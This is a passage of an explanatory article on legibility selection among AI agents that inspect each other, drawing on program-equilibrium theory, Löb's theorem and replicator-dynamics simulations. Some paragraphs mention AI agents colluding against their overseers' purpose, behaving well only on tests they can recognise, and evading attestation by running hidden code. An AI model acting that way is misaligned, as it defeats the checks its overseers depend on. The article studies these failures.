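# Selection for legibility over capability or goodness among AI agents that inspect each other

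## The argument and the ideas it uses

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people or organisations, and they increasingly deal with one another. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), such dealings could plausibly come to outnumber those among humans. Unlike a human negotiator, an AI agent can sometimes inspect the inner workings of another before deciding how to treat it, by examining its code or its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). It can sometimes also test the other agent's behaviour in simulation. An agent is legible if others can easily establish by inspection how it will behave. Selection for legibility is the hypothesis that inspection will make some designs spread because they are legible, whatever their ability or values.

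Suppose a company's purchasing agent must hire one of two other agents to move customer records to a new system. The more capable candidate would do work worth 10 units if it were honest, but if it were dishonest it would copy the records and cause a loss of 20, and the purchasing agent cannot check which it is. The less capable candidate would do work worth 6, and a check costing 0.5 shows that it will behave honestly. If the purchasing agent puts the more capable candidate's chance of honesty at 80 per cent, hiring it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while hiring the other is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. The purchasing agent therefore hires the less capable candidate, even though the more capable one may be just as honest.

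The purchasing agent would reverse its choice in two cases. If it began more than 85 per cent confident that the abler candidate was honest, it would do best to choose that candidate without a check. If it could settle the abler candidate's honesty at a cost of less than 3.6 units, it would do best to check that candidate first and choose the weaker one only if the abler one failed.

A milder version of the problem arises between agents that have no reason to deceive each other. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that when agents of unequal capability must cooperate, the strong ones need to leave written reasoning that the weak ones can understand.

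### The argument in steps

1. Agents cooperate more readily with partners whose conduct they can verify. Without a check, the risk of exploitation counts against the deal, as it did for the abler contractor.
2. Verification costs something, in computing time, delay or access. The verification cost is what an inspector spends to establish one stated property of one agent.
3. The cost depends on the design of the agent under inspection. A short program with a plain rule takes a few lines to analyse, while a large neural network may defeat analysis altogether.
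4. Cooperation therefore goes disproportionately to designs that are cheap to check. Cooperation pays, so those designs earn more and become more common.
5. Cheapness to check is neither capability (how much value an agent produces in a joint task) nor goodness (its disposition to act well towards everyone affected, including where no partner is checking). Selection for cheapness raises capability or goodness only where they happen to accompany it.
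6. Inspectors can reuse their work. A proof, an audit or an analysis tool made for one design serves for every copy of it, so a common design is cheaper to check than a rare one. The population drifts towards a monoculture, in which most members share one design or a few.
7. Copies of a design share its flaws. They fail on the same occasions more often than independent designs would, which is called correlated failure.

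The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, because making a system easier to check may also make it less capable. Participants in an online exchange about self-modifying agents worried about this loss, the legibility tax, as early as 2012. If the tax exceeds the gains from extra cooperation, illegible designs outcompete legible ones. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes how competition pushes people toward illegible designs, because those who refuse to delegate to systems they do not understand lose out. His example is a trading bot that outperforms human traders although its makers cannot explain its profits. He adds that current training methods produce illegible AI, meaning AI whose internal concepts human researchers cannot understand.

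The two pressures can coexist. A trading bot can make money without anyone trusting it, because the exchange enforces each trade, but a contractor with access to customer records needs its clients' trust. How much legibility raises an agent's income should then depend on how much of that income comes from deals in which the agent could cheat its partner.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

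The standard model of such a deal is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, tells it with two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by withholding while the other shares. Sharing is called cooperating and withholding is called defecting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

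| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one unit more: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2. In the one-shot version they meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

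In a program game, each player chooses a program instead of an action, and each program reads the other's text before it acts. A player who switches to a less cooperative program may therefore change the opponent's action too. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Four simple programs, named in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), show what reading makes possible.

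CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, without reading the opponent's code. CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. When both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. But reading code does not guarantee cooperation. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure against the others' harshest punishment, including mutual defection.

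CliqueBot's check is crude because it uses about as little computation as a check can. Two versions with the same rule but different formatting defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. When two FairBots meet, their reasoning looks circular, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports a survey of about 100 computer science students and faculty, who were asked what two FairBots would do with a limit on proof length (a proof budget). Around 95 per cent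 guessed that the search would fail and both would defect.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. The proof system can show from their code that if the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists and the searches succeed. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

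The table gives what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

DefectBot is as easy to read as CooperateBot, but FairBot defects against it. Legibility therefore earns cooperation only when it reveals a readiness to cooperate with the inspector. Critch and colleagues come close to stating the whole argument. They write that programs like FairBot reward "legible cooperation" and do not reward an opponent made of "spaghetti code" that they cannot analyse, even if it would have cooperated. They count this among the attractive properties of such programs. One of the open problems they list is under what conditions a population containing such programs would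 evolve until every member rewarded legible cooperation.

### What an inspection can establish

An inspector may want to know which program is running, how that program will act in the current deal, or what it values. Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Attestation is a way to verify an agent's identity. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip, can prove to a remote party who cannot examine the machine that an expected program is running unmodified. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor, built in simulation, that makes a simple comparison between an agent's model, tools and a hash of its instructions (a short fingerprint of the text) and the approved versions.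 The monitor blocks any agent that doesn't match, whether that agent is malicious or is more capable or kinder than the approved ones.

In the forum thread *How could AIs see each other's source code*, a contributor named PaulK noted that logs and audits might prove that an agent is running certain code without showing whether it is also running other code. To rule that out, an inspector must know how much computing power the agent has. PaulK suggested that agents might require each other to use standardised hardware to prevent tricks, so the pressure towards uniformity could extend to hardware as well as software.

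Knowing which program is running does not reveal how it will act. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with secret code can use attestation to prove that something ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot show that the code deserves trust. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact about the code without disclosing it, but does not show that this code is the code now running. The survey proposes tying the code's hash to an audit, so that anyone who sees the hash can rely on the audit. One audit then covers every copy and can be reused, as the sixth step of the argument describes. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead presents a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. This replaces a judgment about the code with a record of the agent's conduct, but the record covers only what the agent has done so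 far.

An agent's values are even harder to verify. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, concludes that neither attestation nor audit logs can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate. Proving how an agent will act in one deal doesn't establish its values either. Suppose a program cooperates with FairBot and defects against everyone else. FairBot can prove that the program will cooperate with it, so FairBot cooperates and each gets 2, but the program still defects against every other program it meets. Cooperation between two agents also isn't always good for others. Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion, in which AI agents that should be checking each other cooperate against the purpose their human overseers set.

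Commenters in the same forum thread disagreed about whether it could ever be practical for agents to check each other's values. One argued that confirming another agent's motives might require simulating it in full, which would take far more computing power than the other agent has, even though the two are supposed to be equals. Another, Max H, replied with an analogy to airport security. The designers of a checkpoint can succeed without being cleverer than every smuggler, as long as they make smuggling hard enough that most travellers prefer to leave contraband at home. This reply helps most where the inspected agent has something to gain from passing honestly, and Max H conceded that the analogy fails for very adversarial agents or large gaps in power.

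### Selection and partner choice

Under selection, designs that earn more become more common, whether because owners copy them, customers buy them or competitors imitate them. No agent has to want to be legible for this to happen. The usual mathematical form is the replicator equation, in which a design's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff.

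Suppose the four programs each hold a quarter of the population, meet at random and can read each other without reducing their earnings. Average earnings are 0.5 for CooperateBot, 0.75 for DefectBot, 1 for FairBot and 1.25 for CliqueBot, against a population average of 0.875. CliqueBot leads because, unlike FairBot, it exploits CooperateBot. Its lead then grows, since more copies of CliqueBot mean more partners it will cooperate with, and under the replicator equation it takes over the entire population. If FairBot instead starts with 40 per cent and the others with 20 per cent each, FairBot prevails, with some CooperateBots surviving beside it. Both final populations earn 2 per meeting. In this example, the starting shares determine which program wins, and CliqueBot's crude test of identity can beat FairBot's more accommodating test of conduct.

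Random meetings leave out partner choice, where an agent picks from several candidates. In a random meeting, an illegible agent gets to play and may meet someone who cooperates. Where inspectors choose, it may get no deal at all, as happened to the abler contractor. A small difference in the effort needed to verify each candidate can decide who gets the whole contract. Choice can also help the illegible agent, because it can look for the few partners who already know it well or have the resources to check it thoroughly.

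### Which evidence bears on which step

Theorems about program games show that verification can support cooperation between agents that would otherwise defect. Tournaments and experiments can test whether real systems respond to it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, language models playing four social dilemmas scored 0.072 on a normalised scale with no mechanism to support cooperation, close to universal defection, and 0.801 when they could make contracts. Information about partners helped much less: a record of the other player's recent dealings raised the score to 0.321, and a longer record that also traced former partners raised it only to 0.227. The foundation's tentative explanation is "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can grasp what a mechanism changes. This refers to the legibility of the rules, not of the partner, but the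 lower score with the longer record suggests that having more to read can make cooperation harder.

Calculations of proof length and computing time help show how much computation verification takes and how that varies with design. Evidence about the capability lost to legibility comes from experiments that require checkable work and count the failures. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which a leading model had to write its solutions to 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark as small programs that anyone can run against the worked examples. An automated search over those programs, which took little computation, recovered part of the loss, and in some cases all of it. Goodness is much harder to measure than puzzle-solving, so the claim that an agent can have either legibility or good values without the other rests more heavily on constructed examples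 and theory. Measurements of how often deployed models make the same mistakes provide evidence about correlated failure, and historical cases in which buyers or regulators favoured what they could easily inspect provide evidence about the drift towards a few designs.

No single study tests the whole argument. Duclaux and colleagues come closest to testing the part about selection. They let a population of eight programs evolve under the replicator equation and find that it reaches full cooperation, usually with several designs surviving together. But their programs meet at random and use no resources to inspect each other, so an able program never loses a deal because checking it takes too many resources. A full test would have to make inspection use resources, let agents choose their partners, and include designs for which the resources needed for verification vary independently of ability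 and of how the designs treat third parties.

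## Models in which inspection is free but limited

In the simplest models of mutual inspection, programs can read each other's code freely and are limited only by a proof budget. Any effect of selection in these models must come from what one program can prove about another.

Some limit on inspection is unavoidable. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can determine for every program whether it behaves in a given way, such as cooperating with a particular opponent. An inspecting program can search for a proof of how its opponent will behave, but it must eventually stop and act, even if it hasn't found one.

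### Cooperation by proof

Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot with a proof budget, which they call DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. With a budget of k, it searches all strings of up to k characters for a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.

With large enough budgets, two DupocBots cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots. Löb's theorem breaks the circle in their reasoning by way of a sentence about its own provability. In plain words, the argument that Critch and colleagues outline runs like this:

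1. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combined with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs are searching for such a proof. They find it, and they cooperate.
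4. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly the sentence Ψ, which means that steps 2 and 3 have just proved it. Ψ has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

For the formal statement, let S be a proof system that contains Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write S ⊢ φ if S proves the sentence φ, and write □φ for the arithmetical sentence which asserts that φ has a proof in S. Löb's theorem is then:

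If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem to two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so S ⊢ (□B → A) and S ⊢ (□A → B). A proof of A ∧ B yields proofs of both A and B, so S ⊢ (□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)). By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ (A ∧ B). The two programs can use different proof systems if the systems have enough in common.

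A bounded version of the theorem covers the case where a proof must fit within a budget. Suppose S can prove, for every k above some threshold, that a proof of φ within k characters would make φ true. Then for every sufficiently large k, there is a proof of φ within k characters. It fits because writing the number k takes only about log k symbols, so the proof grows much more slowly than the budget. Critch and colleagues had to assume that the proof system can check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker form of this assumption for a specific system, show that it is enough, and verify the whole argument with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

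The result also holds for probabilistic programs. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With a large enough search budget, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent.

Like FairBot, DupocBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound (proves only true statements), because an opponent that it proves will cooperate does cooperate. A budget that is too small can make DupocBot miss chances to cooperate, but it can't make DupocBot exploitable. This guarantee holds only if the opponent runs the code that DupocBot read.

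Löb's theorem can also lead programs to defect against each other. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise it cooperates. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot because it never defects against a cooperator. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the four steps above gives a short proof that both will defect, and both programs find it.

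The time needed to find a proof by searching through strings in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if their search began with the right proof. But the right proof depends on how the other program is written, so they expect a trade-off between "flexibility on implementation standards and speed of verification". Designers who want fast checks would have a reason to agree on a common format. In a model with no penalty for taking time, faster checks don't raise earnings.

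### Do such programs reward legibility?

Critch and colleagues claim in their abstract that agents of this kind "can unexploitably create incentives for cooperation and legibility from other agents". Under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, an opponent that cooperates with DupocBot earns 2 if DupocBot can verify the cooperation and −1 if it cannot. A program that cooperates with DupocBot anyway therefore gains three units per meeting by becoming verifiable.

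Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues prove it with a symmetry argument. If "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped throughout the code of any two programs, and throughout every proof they might find, the proofs remain valid and keep the same length, so the swapped programs make the opposite choices. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so when these two meet, one must cooperate and the other defect. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. At every budget, therefore, DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1.

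CupodBot is only a few lines long and exactly as complicated as DupocBot, but its cooperation is hard to prove. CupodBot cooperates because its search finds nothing, so DupocBot would need to prove, within k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing. DupocBot therefore rewards legibility only in the narrow sense that an opponent's cooperation has a short proof, and a short program with a plain rule may not have one. This means the third step of the argument for selection, that simple designs are easy to check, is not a safe assumption even for very small programs.

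Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that the failure of a search can be hard to prove. AntiBot searches for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of something false, so it defects. If every failed search came with a proof of the resulting action short enough for the same search to find, AntiBot would find a proof that it defects, which is impossible. Some failed searches therefore have no such proof.

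Their example of a cooperator that DupocBot may wrongly turn away is CupodTrollBot. This program searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly the code of CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates with everyone else. Against DupocBot, the meeting goes as follows:

1. DupocBot is not CupodBot, and a sound system cannot prove that it is. CupodTrollBot's search fails, and it cooperates, whatever the budget.
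2. DupocBot's hypothesis that CupodTrollBot will cooperate is therefore true. But it is true only because CupodTrollBot's search fails, so DupocBot needs a proof of that failure.
3. If the proof system contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. Proving that the search fails is therefore about as hard as proving that no proof of about k characters ends in a contradiction.
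4. The system can prove this for any particular k, but nobody knows how long the proof has to be. There is a known lower limit, which grows as some small power of k. Whether a proof of about k characters exists is an open problem in logic.

Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that the proof does not fit, in which case DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. If the proof does fit, both programs cooperate and earn 2. Nobody has proved either outcome, so the example is not a theorem about legible programs beating illegible ones. The result for CupodBot is firmer evidence because it does not depend on this open problem.

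The difficulty in CupodTrollBot's case also depends on the two programs having equal budgets. Since the system can prove the failure of any particular bounded search, an inspector with a vastly larger budget than CupodTrollBot's would find the proof and cooperate.

An inspector that sets a stricter test has more to prove, and may end up with no partners. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore exploits CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues defend this in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* with a joke about the common cold. The virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something that would put them in hospital, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return.

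With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Duclaux and colleagues gave PrudentBot a proof budget and worked out how it treats fourteen programs. To cooperate, this version would need to prove that its partner's search fails when the partner faces DefectBot. Under their convention, such proofs don't fit the budget, so it defects against all fourteen programs, including its own copy. If the proofs do fit, it cooperates with four, including DupocBot and its own copy.

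### Which programs survive

Duclaux and colleagues then ask which programs people would choose and which would spread. Their main experiment uses eight programs and the same payoffs as before. The table gives each program's rule and what happens when it meets DupocBot.

| Program | Rule | Its action | DupocBot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
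| DefectBot | Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects (by convention) |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Defects | Defects |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies the opponent's move | Cooperates | Defects (by convention) |
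| DupocBot | Defects unless it proves that the opponent will cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect | Cooperates | Defects |

Six of the eight cooperate with DupocBot, but DupocBot cooperates with only three of them. TitForTatBot's cooperation is provable because it depends on DupocBot finding a proof about CooperateBot. DBot and EBot cooperate because DupocBot finds no proof about DefectBot, so the open problem arises again.

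Each player may choose one program or pick at random among several with fixed probabilities. A pair of such choices is an equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing. There are infinitely many equilibria here, so Duclaux and colleagues list the 21 "extreme" ones, which are like the corners of a shape whose other points are mixtures of its corners. The equilibria form three separate groups, or components:

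- Sixteen of the extreme equilibria belong to a component in which both players always cooperate and earn 2. The players use DupocBot, either alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
- One stands alone. Each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 11 meetings out of 18, and the average payoff is 1.5.
- Four belong to a component in which both players always defect and earn 0, using DefectBot alone or DefectBot mixed with OBot.

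In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, which makes exploiting CooperateBot and TitForTatBot unprofitable on average. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and DupocBot the rest of the time. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the others, so it averages 3c, and the equilibrium survives only if this is no more than 2. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot and 3 against TitForTatBot, so 2c + 3t must also be no more than 2. The largest value of c + t that satisfies both conditions is 8/9, with c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

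To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues use the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that runs program i, fᵢ the average payoff of that program when it meets random members of the population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Programs with equal earnings keep their relative shares, and a program that is absent at the start never appears.

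The researchers drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible divisions among the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 populations. DupocBot survived with only TitForTatBot in 30 and with only CooperateBot in 7, and it took over the population in 8. DupocBot's final share ranged from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent.

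The three programs can survive together because they all cooperate with one another. Once the others have died out, each of the three earns 2 in every meeting, so selection no longer favors any of them. The final mixture depends on the starting population. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) discusses a related conjecture by the economists Sethi and Somanathan. Many strategies that return good treatment can survive evolutionary pressure, but Sethi and Somanathan expected fewer to last once such strategies compete among themselves. That reduction does not happen among the three programs here, because they all earn the same payoff.

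The outcome is fairly robust to the choice of programs. Removing CupodBot did not change it, and with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except those whose code is exactly DupocBot's, so DefectBot gets a payoff of 3 against it and DupocBot gets 0. In a population of defectors, this can keep DupocBot from spreading for a very long time.

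All populations reached full cooperation again after the researchers added two more programs, one of which was CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"). CIMCIC treats each of the original eight programs exactly as DupocBot does, but its code is different, so DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it. In this case, having two designs that behaved the same way made the population harder to attack. The open problem about proof length has little effect on the overall result. If the disputed proofs do fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations starting from the original eight programs reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting at the end of the longest simulations.

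A more serious limitation is that none of these libraries contains CliqueBot. In a population of CliqueBots and DupocBots, each program earns 2 from its own kind and 0 from the other, so whichever starts with more than half the population takes over. Free inspection can therefore also produce a monoculture. Several designs coexist only if their tests accept partners with different code.

### When inspection reveals only part of a program

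In practice, agents may see much less than each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by replacing the opponent's code with a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The program applies its usual rule to every candidate and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, called its caution. DupocBot loses its guarantee in this setting because the actual opponent may be a candidate with a low probability.

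The transparency level t is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. At 0 the information removes none of the uncertainty, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits on average. The information can be behavioural or syntactic. Behavioural signals tend not to distinguish programs that act alike towards the rest of the library, while syntactic signals tend not to distinguish programs whose code has a similar structure. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

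| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals where they cycle without settling. Programs that insist on certainty need full transparency to cooperate. Less cautious programs can cooperate with less information when it concerns code, but at a caution of 0.8 or 0.9, a lower level of transparency is enough when the information concerns behaviour.

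These figures depend on the convention about proof length. If the disputed proofs fit the budget, full cooperation still arises at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. The setting also has two artificial features that favour cooperation or at least simplify it. All programs in a population are equally cautious, so more trusting programs never compete with more cautious ones. Each program also has the complete list of designs it might meet, which a purchasing agent dealing with strangers would not have.

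More information about an opponent does not help if it has no bearing on how the opponent acts. Suppose a player could always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues call these undetectable deviations. They prove that if both players have them, and each chooses a single program without randomising, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. If two programs cooperate with each other, either player can substitute a lookalike that defects. The opponent sees no difference and still cooperates, so the player who switched earns 3 instead of 2. The cooperative pair is therefore not an equilibrium.

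An inspector might know an agent's maker, size and model family and still be in this position, if trustworthy and treacherous agents could share all those features. Attestation that covers an agent's model but not its instructions would have the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing an agent without looking inside it. The agent can behave well on the test inputs and differently on others, so testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real deal. They connect this with the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

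Free inspection therefore selects for cooperation that a partner can prove, and it can let several designs persist if they cooperate with one another. We can learn little from the models about capability, since every pair of cooperators produces the same payoff, or about goodness, since two agents with harmful aims can prove their cooperation just as well. CooperateBot's survival beside DupocBot is more fragile than the simulations suggest, because the two earn equal payoffs only while DupocBot's search does not reduce its payoff.

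## Models in which inspection costs something

If searching for a proof reduces DupocBot's payoff even slightly, CooperateBot does slightly better and becomes more common, and DefectBot can then return to exploit it. Any such reduction, however small, therefore seems to lead back to mutual defection.

### A charge for each level of reasoning

An informal model in a draft forum post shows that this need not happen. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Players choose among four programs and lose e from their payoff for each level of reasoning their program uses. CooperateBot and DefectBot have no levels. FairBot has one, for its proof search, and PrudentBot has two, because its test refers to a proof within a proof.

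This model allows proofs of any length. The table shows what each row's program earns against each column's program, before the charge.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | e |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2e |

Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, since either player could switch to CooperateBot, still get 2 and avoid the inspection charge. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot. If each player must settle on one of the four programs, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

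A mixture of programs can do much better. Let x be the share of CooperateBots and y the share of PrudentBots, and let the rest be FairBots. Average earnings after the charge are then:

- CooperateBot gets 2 from everyone except PrudentBot, so it earns 2 − 2y.
- FairBot gets 2 from everyone, so it earns 2 − e.
- PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the others, so it earns 2 + x − 2e.

The three payoffs are equal when x = e and y = e/2, which leaves a share of 1 − 3e/2 for FairBot. Every program then earns 2 − e, the same as a FairBot earns against another FairBot. A DefectBot entering this population would get 3 from the CooperateBots and 1 from everyone else, or 1 + 2e on average, so it gains nothing by entering as long as e is at most 1/3.

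When each level of reasoning deducts 0.1 from an agent's payoff, the mixture is 10 per cent CooperateBot, 5 per cent PrudentBot and 85 per cent FairBot. Each type earns 1.9, and a DefectBot would earn 1.2. The CooperateBots can skip inspection and avoid the deduction because the FairBots keep DefectBots out. The PrudentBots exploit the CooperateBots, and the extra point they gain from each such meeting offsets the deduction for their second level of reasoning.

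To replace PrudentBot, a program would have to defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot. No program can do this with only one level of reasoning. If the proof system were inconsistent, everything would have a proof, so the program would find the same proofs about FairBot as about CooperateBot and would defect against both. A consistent proof system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule this case out. FairBot therefore never finds a proof that the program will cooperate, and defects against it.

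Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, and a population can get stuck in it. In a population of only DefectBots and FairBots, FairBot earns more than DefectBot only if its share is above the charge e, so it needs a starting share of more than 10 per cent when e is 0.1. For charges between 1/4 and 1/3, a commenter on the draft found another equilibrium, which contains all four programs and has a lower payoff than the cooperative mixture.

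The cooperative mixture is not stable either. When the draft's author simulated selection among the programs, a small disturbance sent the population spiralling slowly away from it into a large cycle. FairBots make up almost the whole population for most of the cycle. CooperateBots slowly spread because they avoid the charge, PrudentBots then multiply by exploiting them, and FairBots replace the PrudentBots once few CooperateBots are left to exploit. DefectBots stay very rare. For small charges, almost every starting population ended up in this cycle, although the author did not prove this.

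The model gives no advantage to programs that are easy to inspect, because the penalty for inspection depends on the inspector's own reasoning. FairBot's penalty is e whether its partner is one line long or a million. The model therefore favours programs that incur a small penalty when they inspect others. It doesn't support the practical lesson one reader drew, that anyone who wants cooperation should be comprehensible. Another commenter raised the problem of the fixed penalty and suggested that it should depend on the length of the program FairBot reads, or the time FairBot takes to find and check the proof.

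That change alone would still not reward legibility. Suppose FairBot came in a short version and a long version that behaved identically. Reading the long one would reduce an inspector's payoff more, but inspectors would treat both versions alike, and both versions would lose the same amount by reading others. The two versions would therefore earn the same payoff, and only inspectors would benefit from the short one being easier to read.

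### The trust game

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) puts an explicit price on inspection. In its main example, Alice is considering whether to let an AI agent from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the agent cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the savings and the profit. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

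| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, Alice expects the agent to defect and refuses. Now suppose she can pay c to run the agent in a simulation that shows for certain what it will do, and the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real deal. If she always inspected, Bobble would always have the agent cooperate, and she would be wasting her money. If she never inspected, it would always defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both randomise:

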